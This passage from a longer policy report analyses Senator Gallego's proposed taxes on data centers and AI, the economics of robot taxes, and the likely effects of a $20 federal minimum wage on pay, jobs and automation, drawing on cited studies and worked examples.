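Union contracts protect people who already have jobs, which may leave young jobseekers worse off. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that German factories which installed industrial robots mostly kept their existing workers, often giving them new tasks, but hired fewer young people. German unions and works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff within a company, are much stronger than US unions and probably contributed to both results.

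American dockworkers made a similar trade when shipping containers arrived in the 1960s. The union in New York accepted smaller crews in exchange for a guaranteed annual income for its existing members. Those members did well under the deal, but the port went from more than 30,000 dockworkers in the 1950s to a few thousand, and most of the people who would once have followed their fathers onto the docks had to find other work.

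If unions in AI-exposed occupations won strong rules against layoffs, employers would have even more reason to cut staff by not replacing those who leave. A union could try to prevent this by bargaining over hiring, as the writers did in a small way with their minimum staffing rule. Construction unions go further. Their employers pay into joint training funds for every hour of work, and their contracts often set how many apprentices a contractor can or must take on. But construction union members build data centers and have less to fear from AI than most. A union of programmers or insurance staff could ask for a quota of trainees on every team, but it would first need enough members to make an employer listen.

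## What would taxes on data centers and AI raise, and who would pay them?

Gallego's tax on data centers could raise billions of dollars a year, but probably far less than a large public jobs program would cost. The owners of existing data centers would pay most of it at first, and their customers would pay more of it over time. The tax would do little to stop employers from replacing people, because AI is often so much cheaper than a salary that a 10% tax on computing wouldn't change their decision. Economists have a reasonable case for a light, temporary tax on automation, but that is a different tax from Gallego's.

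### What Gallego would tax

Boan reports that the plan would impose a 10% excise tax on data centers' gross receipts and end all their tax deductions. The plan goes well beyond Gallego's earlier position. In May he called data centers a "necessary evil" that should lose their tax breaks, according to Phoenix New Times' *Gallego strikes middle ground on ‘necessary evil’ Arizona data centers*. He had also proposed making them pay for the local power grid upgrades they require, according to NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*.

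The tax on AI itself is much vaguer. Senator Ruben Gallego's office mentions "a tax on data centers and AI", and Reason mentions taxes on AI companies, but neither gives a rate or defines AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a tax on AI companies' revenue, a tax on their windfall profits and a charge per token, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A company that was losing money would owe a revenue tax but not a profits tax. A flat charge per token would raise the prices of cheap models by the largest percentage. Ten cents per million tokens would add 1% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million and double the price of one that costs ten cents.

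Gallego most likely intends the revenue for the plan's social programs, not for the higher minimum wage. Reason doesn't say how much each program would get. The wage increase would still cost the government money, for example when it buys home care from agencies that employ low-paid workers.

### A data center with $100 million in receipts

Suppose a data center takes in $100 million a year, spends $80 million and keeps $20 million as profit. A 10% tax on its gross receipts would cost $10 million, or half the profit. Because the business can't deduct its costs from the taxed amount, one with a lower profit margin would lose a larger share of its profit.

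| Profit before the new tax, on receipts of $100 million | Tax owed | Tax as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million | 20% |
| $20 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $5 million | $10 million | 200% |

If the owner passed on the whole 10% tax, prices would rise by about 11%, because the tax would also apply to the increase. Receipts of $111.1 million, less $11.1 million in tax, would leave the original $100 million.

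Critics of a similar proposal have focused on the first outcome, in which the owner pays. In a white paper that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) posted in August, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon suggested a gross receipts tax with a rate in the low single digits. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, calculated that a 4% tax could take 40% to 200% of a company's net income, depending on its expenses. At Gallego's 10%, the same companies would owe 100% to 500%. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, made the same objection to Wyden's tax for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

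The arithmetic is right, but it holds prices constant, and those rates could not last. A company that owed more in tax than it made in profit would raise its prices or close. Its American competitors would owe the same tax, so they would raise theirs too.

The faster owners could change the amount of computing they offered, the faster prices would rise. The owner of an existing data center has already paid for the building and the chips, and will keep it running as long as revenue after tax covers electricity, staff and repairs. If every data center is full, prices are already as high as customers will pay. A tax wouldn't make customers willing to pay more, so owners would absorb most of it at first.

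Over a few years, most of the tax would shift to customers. Chips wear out or become obsolete, and investors would replace them or build new data centers only if they expected a normal return after tax. Capacity would therefore grow more slowly until scarcity pushed prices up.

The effect on final prices would be modest. If computing makes up half the cost of an AI product, a full 11% increase in the price of computing would add about $1.10 to a $20 subscription and less than $300 to a tool that costs an employer $5,000 a year. That increase would hardly matter to an employer comparing the tool with a $50,000 salary. The tax, as Boan describes it, isn't limited to AI, so the customers affected would also include hospitals that store records in data centers and banks that process payments there.

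### What "end all tax deductions" could mean

Literally ending all deductions would cost data centers more than the excise tax would. Companies normally deduct their costs and pay the 21% federal corporate income tax only on their profits. Without any deductions, the data center in the example would owe 21% of its $100 million in revenue, or $21 million, which is more than its profit. The excise tax would bring the bill to $31 million.

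Gallego more likely means the special tax breaks he criticized in May. The biggest federal one is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase instead of over several years. If a company buys $1 billion of chips, an immediate deduction saves it $210 million in tax that year, whereas equal deductions over five years would save it $42 million a year. The total is the same, so the company gains only from having the money sooner. At 5% interest, that is worth about $19 million, or about 2% of the chips' price.

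This makes annual figures for tax breaks look larger than the lasting benefit. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and that Amazon's effective federal rate was 1.4%. Some of that tax is only delayed, but a company can keep postponing part of its bill for as long as its spending on equipment grows each year.

### Companies that use their own data centers

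A tax on receipts works best when one company runs a data center and sells its services to another. But Meta runs data centers mainly for its own social networks and AI models, and Google uses many of its for search and video. Advertisers pay these companies for ads, and nobody pays a separate bill for the computing.

Suppose a property company owns a building and rents it for $30 million to a cloud company, which fills it with chips and sells the computing to an AI developer for $100 million. If the law counts both payments as data center receipts, the tax is $13 million. If the cloud company owns the building too, the tax is $10 million. If the AI developer owns everything and uses it for its own products, there may be no data center receipts to tax.

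The tax could therefore favor the largest technology companies, which can afford their own data centers, over start-ups that rent. To prevent this, the Treasury would have to estimate what a company using its own data centers would have paid an outside provider for the same computing. Tax authorities already make similar estimates when a multinational's subsidiaries trade with each other, and these lead to long disputes. Wyden's version includes a minimum tax on large users of data centers, but Lautz and colleagues object that it could apply to companies that have only complicated financial ties to one.

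A tax on electricity would avoid most of this, because a data center uses electricity whether its owner sells the computing or uses it internally. It would also encourage efficiency, unlike a tax on receipts. In 2026, Virginia approved the first statewide tax specifically on data centers' electricity use, but kept its much older tax break for the industry (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

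### Would data centers move abroad?

A company can't move an existing data center, but it can build the next one in Canada or the Persian Gulf. It can train AI models almost anywhere with enough power and chips. Answering an American user's question from abroad adds a fraction of a second, which matters for some uses but not for drafting a report.

Lautz and colleagues warn that taxing only American data centers could push AI investment overseas. The risk is serious at 10%, which is a large share of most companies' profit margins. But a company deciding where to build also needs a reliable power supply, permission to import advanced chips, and customers willing to store their data in another country. Some companies would accept a higher tax to get electricity a year sooner.

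Congress could reduce the incentive to move data centers abroad by taxing computing sold to American customers wherever the data center is, much as a state sales tax applies to goods made outside the state. The federal government would then have to collect the tax from foreign companies, and their governments might retaliate against American exporters.

### How much would it raise?

Coverage of the plan includes no revenue estimate. The closest published estimate is the Tax Foundation's analysis of a bill by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia that would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, or $18.2 billion after allowing for a slightly smaller economy. It would raise $6.9 billion in the first year but lose money from 2034 on, because companies would be claiming deductions they could not take earlier.

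Warner's bill exempts buildings with a high environmental rating and those that do little AI work. All three scenarios modeled by Lautz and colleagues imply about $144 billion in total data center investment in 2027, and in the central case the bill would affect $65 billion of it. If Gallego removed the tax break for all data center investment, the same method would give about $66 billion in revenue over ten years. The true figure could be higher, because the Tax Foundation's article cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that a few large companies will invest $581 billion in 2026, much of it in data centers. A jobs program for a million people would cost $52 billion a year, as worked out earlier, so $66 billion raised over a decade would fund it for little more than one year.

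The excise tax could raise more, because it would apply every year and to all receipts. Raising $52 billion a year at a 10% rate would require $520 billion in taxable receipts. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, put worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at roughly $420 billion in 2025. The market has grown quickly since, but only part of it is in the United States. Congress's estimators would also subtract between a fifth and a quarter of the gross revenue, because companies that pay an excise tax have less profit subject to income tax. The tax could plausibly fund a program for several hundred thousand people, but it seems unlikely to cover millions along with expanded unemployment insurance and family leave.

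Official estimates of the revenue would help. Public Citizen's *Response to Senator Wyden’s data center tax proposal* (2026), which supports an excise tax on data centers, asked the Finance Committee to have Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimate how much ending bonus depreciation would raise.

### Does the tax code favor machines?

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has proposed a tax on AI providers. He argued in the American Prospect that companies save on taxes when they automate a job "because we currently tax wages but not AI". The tax code does favor automation, but Casar slightly oversimplifies, because AI companies owe income tax once they make a profit.

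*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, estimated an effective tax rate on labor of between 25% and 34%. It estimated that the rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts introduced full bonus depreciation. Congress made that tax break permanent in 2025.

A gap like this can make automation profitable even when it is wasteful. Suppose a worker earns $50,000, and payroll tax brings the employer's cost to $53,825. A machine that does the same work for $52,000 saves the company $1,825. But the Treasury loses $3,825 in payroll tax, so the company and the government together are $2,000 worse off. The company buys the machine only because of the tax, even though the machine uses more resources than the worker did.

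Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo prefer to tax labor less and capital more, which in their model would raise employment by about 4%. They support a special tax on automation mainly as a fallback if Congress won't make that broader change. Their work therefore fits a tax on data centers less well than it fits the promise in Gallego's June memo to stop the tax code from favoring automation. It also describes decisions where the costs are close, such as the choice between a $52,000 machine and a $50,000 worker. If software can do the same work for $5,000, equal tax treatment won't save the job, and society gains a good deal from the switch even though the worker may not.

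### How high should a robot tax be?

Economists who have tried to calculate the best tax on robots mostly arrive at a low or temporary one. In their models, the tax slows automation, which keeps up demand for the workers robots would replace. That raises the pay of people the government has trouble helping in other ways, but the economy produces less.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) that the best tax rate on robots is between 1% and 3.7%. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a robot tax makes sense while people who chose routine occupations before robots arrived are still working, and that it should be phased out as they retire. Younger people can still choose other careers, and a permanent tax would discourage them from doing so.

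Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi made a stronger case for intervention in *Inefficient Automation* (2025). Displaced workers need time to find a new occupation and usually can't borrow enough to live on while they do. Employers ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate. Beraja and Zorzi found that the government should slow automation considerably, even if it isn't trying to reduce inequality and already provides generous benefits. This is probably the best academic support for what Gallego wants his robot tax to do, although it supports delaying automation rather than keeping the old jobs permanently.

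These models are only a rough guide to AI in 2026, because they mostly draw on industrial robots or routine work, while AI is spreading through office occupations that earlier researchers assumed were fairly safe. They do suggest that a robot tax should be low and temporary. An 11% increase in the price of computing is well above Costinot and Werning's range, but the comparison is loose because they studied a tax on robots, and computing is only one of the many things a business needs to run AI.

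### What happens to government revenue if AI replaces workers?

A separate argument for new taxes concerns federal revenue rather than slowing automation. About three-quarters of that revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to work by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that Ramzanali cites. If income shifts from wages to capital, which the law taxes more lightly, the government could collect less even as the economy grows.

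How much the Treasury would lose when software replaces a worker depends on where the money that paid her goes. An unmarried worker earning $50,000 brings in about $11,500 in federal income and payroll taxes. If software costing $5,000 replaces her, her employer's profit rises by $48,825. Taxed at the full 21% rate, that profit returns about $10,250 to the Treasury, so it loses little. If the software costs $45,000, profit rises by only $8,825, the extra corporate tax is about $1,850, and most of the money goes to an AI company. Ramzanali says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. In that case, the Treasury loses about $9,600 a year, at least until the worker finds another job or the AI company becomes profitable.

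Lautz and colleagues think existing taxes on corporate profits, capital gains and property will probably capture unusually large returns from AI. They may be right in the long run, but if displaced workers need help in 2028, revenue collected in 2035 will come too late. Casar's best argument for an AI tax is that it would raise money even if layoffs came before AI companies' profits. The gross receipts tax Gallego chose has the same advantage, which is the main argument for it.

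In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Korinek and Lockwood argue that if AI displaces much human labor, governments should rely mainly on taxes on consumption, which people pay whether their income comes from wages, shares or benefits. In their view, taxes on AI systems would become important only later, if autonomous systems produced most of the economy's output and used a growing share of it, leaving human consumption too small a tax base. With unemployment at 4.0%, the United States is nowhere near that stage. Gallego's proposal to raise capital gains taxes is more useful now, because it would reach people who get rich from AI without anyone having to define AI. However, investors owe the tax only when they sell, and many would delay selling.

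### The case against

Public finance economists generally dislike taxes on the things businesses use in production. Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that a tax on computing power is about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards. A tax on consumer purchases reduces how much people buy, but a tax on computing also pushes companies toward worse methods of production, such as doing by hand what software could do better, and everyone ends up with less. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a version of this result in 1971, but they assumed that the government could set its other taxes freely. It often can't, and the case for a robot tax starts from that limit.

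Congress would also have to write definitions that companies couldn't easily get around. Warner's bill counts a building as an AI data center if at least 20% of its use is for AI, but Lautz and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to measure that share. A robot tax would be even harder to define. It would clearly cover a warehouse robot, but it's much less certain whether it should cover a self-checkout machine or an accounting program that added an AI feature in its last update.

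Some of the alternatives on Ramzanali's list, such as a layoff tax, don't require a definition of automation. A layoff tax would charge employers for each person they dismiss, whatever the reason. Unemployment insurance already works partly like this, since states charge higher rates to employers whose former workers claim more benefits. But a layoff tax would not address the main damage so far, which comes from employers hiring fewer beginners, and could worsen it by making each new hire riskier.

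A general tax on AI would also fall on uses that help workers. A data center tax would add as much to the cost of a nurse's note-taking software as to the cost of a program that replaces call center staff. Casar would charge individual users a lower rate than big corporations, but many big corporations give AI to employees they intend to keep.

Reason is harsher about the plan as a whole, calling it a "sprawling populist platform". It warns that employers would cut jobs to pay their taxes, which is most plausible for the gross receipts tax because a company would owe it even in a year when it lost money. But data centers have few employees to lay off, so the tax would do harm mainly by raising prices and reducing the number of new data centers. Reason is also concerned about companies built around autonomous machines. That concern applies to the robot tax as well as to the limits on automation,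 since the tax would raise these companies' costs even if they had never employed anyone to do the work.

Reason also objects that requiring employers to bargain over technology would put employees on an equal footing with owners, although employers could still refuse employees' demands. It expects unions to exploit the plan's new labor offices, but that is hard to judge until Gallego says what powers the offices would have.

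Many of these disagreements come from treating different aims as one. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers are choosing a tax before deciding what they want it to do. A policy brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, separates three aims: sharing gains more fairly, addressing AI's specific harms and giving the public a stake in AI companies. Gallego wants both revenue and less automation, but if the robot tax succeeds in discouraging automation, it will raise little for his social programs.

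### Construction jobs and the split among unions

Building a data center takes many more people than running one. Virginia has more data centers than any other state. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state's legislative audit commission, found that a typical large data center needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months, and about 50 once it is open. The commission estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in the state, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses, and that most of the benefit came from construction.

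Electricians' work therefore depends on companies continuing to start new projects, which is why the building trades unions have become some of the industry's most useful allies. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in September 2026, unions of electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, ironworkers, sheet metal workers and insulators joined OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and its data center company QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance. The alliance's first campaigns are in seven states, including Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania. It offers to work with officials on standards for data centers and hopes to prevent bans on building them. Kenneth Cooper, president of the electricians' union, said that blanket bans would "threaten good middle-class jobs".

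Unions whose members may have to compete with AI see data centers differently, because a call center worker or a truck driver gets none of the construction wages and may lose a job to the software that runs inside. The coalition has exposed this tension in the labor movement, according to Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*. Some of these unions favor taxing the industry. The presidents of the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, Gallego's fellow Arizona Democrat, that would use taxes on technology companies to help workers. In endorsements that Kelly's office published with the *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union praised the bill for ensuring that "a Big Tech tax contributes directly" to workers and communities.

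Members of both kinds of union also live near data centers and pay electricity bills. The alliance's poll in Ohio found that 67% of people viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably. Opinion reversed when the question included promises of low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue, but an industry group has an incentive to test the most attractive promises.

Gallego's tax is a compromise between these camps, since it would let construction continue and take a share of the proceeds. It is much milder than the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause all new data centers until there are safeguards on AI. It could still reduce work for the building trades. If the price of computing rose by 11% and customers kept spending the same amount, they would buy 10% less of it. With demand growing at, say, 20% a year, construction would be about seven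 months behind where it would be without the tax. Electricians could tolerate that delay, but they would lose much more work if companies built in other countries instead.

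## What would a $20 minimum wage do to pay, jobs and automation?

A $20 federal minimum wage would raise pay for up to a quarter of American employees, with the largest gains in states that still use the federal rate of $7.25. It would probably also eliminate some jobs, though economists disagree widely about how many. It would have little effect on whether AI replaces office workers, because the software often costs far less than any legal wage. But it would give employers more reason to automate low-paid routine work, such as running a checkout.

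### The steps to $20

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 since 2009. Boan reports that Gallego's October plan would raise it in phases, starting in 2027 and reaching $20 by 2030. The phases are probably close to those in his February bill, the *Give America a Raise Act* (2026), whose increases would start two to three months after it became law.

| Time since the law took effect | Ordinary minimum | Full-time yearly pay | Tipped workers, before tips | New hires under 20 |
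|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | $7.25 | $15,080 | $2.13 | $4.25 |
| Start | $10.00 | $20,800 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 1 year | $13.00 | $27,040 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 2 years | $16.50 | $34,320 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 3 years | $20.00 | $41,600 | $12.50 | $12.00 |

Waiters and other tipped workers have a lower minimum wage because employers can count tips toward the legal wage. The bill would raise this lower minimum to $20 over six years and then replace it with the ordinary minimum. It would also phase out the lower rate that employers may pay new hires under age 20 for their first 90 days. The low rates that some employers pay disabled workers under special certificates would be phased out too.

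In his June speech, Gallego wanted to peg the minimum wage to inflation so that politicians couldn't keep blocking increases, according to Blog for Arizona's *Senator Ruben Gallego Proposes a $20 an Hour Minimum Wage*. His bill goes further and pegs it to inflation or GDP growth, whichever is higher. It doesn't specify whether GDP growth should be adjusted for inflation, as it is in the headline figures. Unadjusted GDP usually grows faster than a typical worker's pay, partly because the population grows too. If it grew by 4% a year and typical pay by 3%, the minimum wage would gain about 10% on typical pay in a decade. Congress should settle this before passing the bill, because the difference grows every year.

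### Where $20 would make the most difference

Thirty states and Washington, D.C., require more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. In January 2027 Michigan will join the 17 states and D.C. that have a minimum of at least $15, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Sixteen states will raise their minimum wages on January 1*. Tukwila, a city in Washington state, will require $22.45. About 55 million people work in the 20 states that still use the federal rate, though hardly anyone earns exactly $7.25.

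Economists usually judge a minimum wage by comparing it with the median wage, which half of workers earn more than. Zipperer (2026) projects in *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage* that $20 would be two-thirds of the national median in 2030. The federal minimum peaked at about 61% of the median in 1968. If prices rise by 3% a year, $20 in 2030 will buy only about what $18 buys now.

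A $20 minimum would be much higher relative to local wages in some places than in others. The Cato Institute puts the 2025 median wage in the San Jose area, the highest of any U.S. metropolitan area, at $40.41 an hour. If wages grow everywhere at the national rate that Zipperer projects, $20 will be about 42% of the median in San Jose in 2030, and about 90% in a town where the median was $19 in 2025. Employers in that town would have to pay a beginner nearly as much as they now pay someone with years of experience.

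Living costs vary too, though not always enough to make up for this. Zipperer estimates that in 2025, each parent in a two-earner family with one child needed to earn about $23 an hour in Los Angeles County and about $15 in rural Early County, Georgia. A national $20 minimum would still leave the Los Angeles family short in 2030, and it could be more than many Early County employers can afford. Tying the minimum to local wages would reduce that risk, but it would leave the poorest places with the lowest legal pay.

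### Two forecasts that mostly agree

Boan reports that, according to Gallego's plan, the increase would raise Arizonans' annual wages by just over $2,400. This is presumably an average for workers who would get a raise, since many Arizonans already earn well over $20 an hour. Gluck (2026), in *Arizona minimum wage to rise in 2027*, explains that the state minimum was $15.15 in 2026 and that a law voters approved in 2006 raises it every year with inflation. At 3% inflation, it would reach about $17 by 2030 without Gallego's plan. The plan would then give a full-time worker on the state minimum about $6,100 more a year, and someone earning $19 about $2,100 more, so an average of $2,400 is plausible.

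Zipperer estimates that 39.6 million workers nationally would get a raise, averaging $4,400 a year for full-time work. In the 20 states where the minimum wage is $7.25, the average would be $6,200. He took wages from the government's 2025 household survey and projected them to 2030, allowing for increases that states have scheduled. He also counted people earning up to $23, because employers tend to raise pay that is just above a new minimum. He left out city minimums, which makes the total somewhat too high, and did not subtract any lost jobs. His employer, the partly union-funded Economic Policy Institute, supports a minimum of this size.

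The Employment Policies Institute, a conservative nonprofit unrelated to the Economic Policy Institute, estimates that Gallego's plan would eliminate 2.3 million jobs. Richard Berman, a public relations executive with clients in the restaurant industry, founded the institute in 1991. Its model draws on research by the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and other economists, according to The Daily Signal's *Democrats’ Minimum Wage Hike Would Make Life Less Affordable*. In an earlier paper on a $17 minimum, the Employment Policies Institute (2023) used the CBO's method to predict 1.2 million lost jobs, 63% of them among people aged 16 to 24.

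In its closest comparable estimate, from 2021, the CBO predicted that a $15 minimum by 2025 would eliminate 1.4 million jobs. It assumed that employment would fall by 4.8% for each 10% increase in affected workers' average pay (an own-wage elasticity of −0.48). An economist quoted by Common Dreams (2021) objected that the CBO had given extra weight to papers that found large losses, and put job losses below 500,000. By Zipperer's figures, $15 would have been about 58% of the median wage in 2025, so Gallego's $20 is a more ambitious increase.

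The two institutes could agree about who gets a raise and still disagree about jobs if they used different ratios of the percentage change in employment to the percentage change in pay. If Zipperer's 39.6 million workers would earn around $20 an hour after the increase, $4,400 is a raise of about 12%. Multiplying that by the CBO's ratio of 0.48 gives a fall in employment of 5.8%, or about 2.3 million jobs, though the Employment Policies Institute may have reached its number differently. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, calculated a median ratio of −0.02 for 27 state increases since 2010, which would put the loss at under 100,000 jobs.

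Low-paid workers as a group would earn more in total even if 2.3 million of them lost their jobs. If they all worked full time, the 37.3 million who kept their jobs would gain about $164 billion a year, and the others would lose about $86 billion. But those who lost their jobs would lose their whole income so that the rest could earn 12% more, and customers and business owners would pay for the raises.

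### What happened in California

California's fast-food law is the best American test of a $20 minimum wage. In April 2024 it raised the minimum at large chains from $16 to $20, about three-quarters of the state's median wage. Gallego's plan would set a lower ratio of minimum to median wage in most states.

The most pessimistic estimates come from Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*. They compared fast-food employment in California with the rest of the country, using job counts from employers' unemployment insurance records. Their first version found that employment fell by 2.3% to 3.9%, or about 18,000 jobs, while pay rose by roughly 8%, as summarized in *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. For the revision, they added a second government data set, which tracks individual workers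 as they join and leave employers. After one year, employment had fallen by 3% in the original data and 1.5% in the second data set. After two years, it had fallen by about 3.5% in both.

Dube used the same two data sets but compared California with the 20 states where the minimum wage is $7.25. He found that pay rose 7%. A simple comparison gave an elasticity of −0.19, or a loss of about 1.3% of jobs. When he gave more weight to states whose fast-food employment had followed a similar path before the law, the estimated loss fell to about 0.3%. Across 32 versions of the analysis, the elasticity ranged from −0.29 to +0.26, so some versions showed job gains.

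Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, and Denis Sosinskiy used private data instead. They took pay data from the payroll company Square and from job advertisements on Glassdoor, and used cell phone locations to count the workers entering each restaurant. Fortune (2026) reported that they found pay rose by 11% and employment did not fall. An earlier study by researchers at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco, reached a similar conclusion, according to Truthout.

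Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened to California's restaurants without the law. Clemens and his colleagues wrote for the Cato Institute that their estimate of the job loss rose to 3.2% when they adjusted for the state's earlier trend in fast-food employment, and to 3.6% when they adjusted for how its other industries were doing. Dube's adjustment for earlier trends made the estimated loss smaller. Since reasonable corrections for the same problem change the estimate in opposite directions, no single estimate is very reliable.

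Staff turnover also affects the job counts. If one worker quits halfway through a pay period and another replaces her, the payroll records can include both, although the restaurant has only one position. Dube found that far fewer workers left their jobs after the raise, so the count could fall a little even at restaurants that kept as many people on each shift. This may explain part of the early gap between the two data sets, but it is less convincing now that both show the same loss after two years. Dube's worker-level data ended in 2024, too early to capture that loss.

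The evidence therefore leans toward a small loss of jobs. A 3.5% fall in employment with a 7% or 8% rise in pay implies an elasticity of between −0.44 and −0.5, close to the CBO's figure. But if pay rises 8% and employment falls 3.5%, total wages still rise by about 4%. The Sling's *Was California's 2024 Minimum Wage Increase for Fast-Food Workers Bad Economic Policy?* makes this its main reply, arguing that a slight fall in employment doesn't mean the law harmed workers overall. Fast-food workers also change jobs often, so some of the lost employment would be longer gaps between jobs instead of permanent unemployment.

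Customers paid for part of the raise. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, found that restaurant prices in four California metropolitan areas rose by 3.3% to 3.6% more than in 17 areas elsewhere. Reich and Sosinskiy put the increase at about 1.5%. A $12 meal would cost about 18 cents more by the lower estimate and up to 43 cents more by the higher one. Gallego told NOTUS that dealing with inflation requires higher wages. Higher wages would help low-paid workers cope with past price increases but would also push prices up slightly.

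California's experience doesn't show what would happen in a low-wage state. Its fast-food workers already earned at least $16, so their average raise was modest. For a Mississippi cashier earning $12, going to $20 over three years would be a 67% raise, and no American study covers an increase that large relative to local pay. On the other hand, Californians could avoid the chains' higher prices by going to small restaurants that the law exempted. A national minimum would raise costs at both, so the chains would lose fewer customers to small restaurants.

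### Why a higher wage might not cost jobs

In a simple market, raising wages makes employers use less labor. The result can be different when employers have monopsony power, which is the power to hold wages down, as landowners had in Andhra Pradesh. Employers can have this power even when there are many of them, because workers may not know about better jobs or be able to travel to them. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) argues that companies have used it for decades to keep pay low.

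Suppose a restaurant pays ten workers $14 an hour and would have to offer $15 to attract an eleventh. If it then has to pay the others $15 too, hiring her costs $25 an hour, $15 for her wage and $10 for the others' raises. If each worker brings in $22 an hour, the restaurant leaves the job vacant. Under a $15 minimum, it must pay everyone $15 anyway, so the eleventh worker costs only $15 and is worth hiring. She is still worth hiring at a $20 minimum, but at $23 each worker costs more than they bring in, so the restaurant starts cutting staff.

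A minimum wage can raise employment up to a certain level and reduce it above that, and the level varies by place. The rate at which workers left California's chains fell by 1.7% to 4.2% for each 1% increase in pay, which Dube reads as evidence of monopsony power. Employers also save on hiring and training when fewer people leave, which pays for part of the raise. But this doesn't show that employers everywhere can absorb a $20 minimum, and those in towns where $20 would be 90% of the median wage are the least likely to manage it.

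### Do higher minimum wages make employers automate?

Critics of Gallego's plan point to the ordering kiosks at McDonald's, and California Globe cites the conservative Heritage Foundation's claim that employers respond to minimum wage increases by automating. As with union raises, this is most likely when a machine costs about as much as a person. If a machine costs $45,000 a year and saves 3,000 hours of work, it saves money once the wage passes $15 an hour. A restaurant would keep its staff at $13 an hour but buy the machine at $20.

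In *People versus Machines* (2018), Grace Lordan and David Neumark used US household survey data from 1980 to 2015 to study how minimum wage increases affected workers with no more than a high school education. They called a job automatable if it consisted largely of routine tasks. When a state raised its minimum wage by 10%, the share of these workers' employment in automatable jobs fell by about 1%. Workers in such jobs also became more likely to end up without work or in a worse job, and older workers in manufacturing did especially badly.

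This is good evidence that minimum wages push some people out of routine work, but Lordan and Neumark did not observe whether employers bought machines to replace them. Employers might instead have moved the work abroad or done without it. In *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China* (2021), Haichao Fan, Yichuan Hu and Lixin Tang used data on robots and found that manufacturers facing higher minimum wages were more likely to adopt robots.

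Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan found a narrower effect in *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (2019). After minimum wage increases, American employment fell in low-paid jobs that involve routine mental tasks, such as cashier jobs, but not in routine manual jobs. Other low-paid jobs grew at about the same time, so overall employment changed little. The finding is relevant to AI because software is best at routine mental tasks.

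Kiosks are a weak example of automation caused by minimum wages. In *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (2022), Orley Ashenfelter and Štěpán Jurajda found that McDonald's restaurants across the country were no more likely to install touch screens where the minimum wage had gone up. McDonald's seems to have wanted them everywhere, and employers will install a machine that is profitable at $7.25 an hour whether or not Congress raises the minimum wage. McDonald's covered the higher wages mainly by charging more for Big Macs.

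Much AI software is already far cheaper than the workers it could replace. A $5,000 tool that does one person's full-time job for a year costs about $2.40 an hour, well below any plausible minimum wage. Even for customer service representatives, whose median pay was only about $20.70 an hour in 2024, raising the lowest wages by a dollar or two would rarely change an employer's decision to automate.

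Monopsony power also complicates this argument. In the restaurant example, an eleventh worker costs $25 an hour before the increase, so the owner would prefer a machine that does the job for $21. With a $20 minimum, the worker is cheaper than the machine. A higher minimum can discourage automation where employers have been buying machines to avoid raising everyone's pay. Nobody has shown how common this is, and the studies of routine jobs suggest that the usual effect, more automation, is stronger.

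For the displaced workers Gallego wants to help, the minimum wage may matter more in their next job than in the one they lost. Home health and personal care aides earned a median of about $35,000 in 2024, and current AI can't do most of their work. With a $20 minimum, a former call center worker who became a full-time aide would earn close to her old pay. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for much of this care, so unless it paid agencies more, they would hire fewer aides.

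### The objections from Arizona

Danny Seiden of the Arizona Chamber of Commerce & Industry told Boan that the market is better suited to raising pay than a politician in Washington. The signing bonuses he cites suggest that employers compete for staff. But a bonus can also attract new workers without raising everyone else's pay, which an employer with monopsony power would want.

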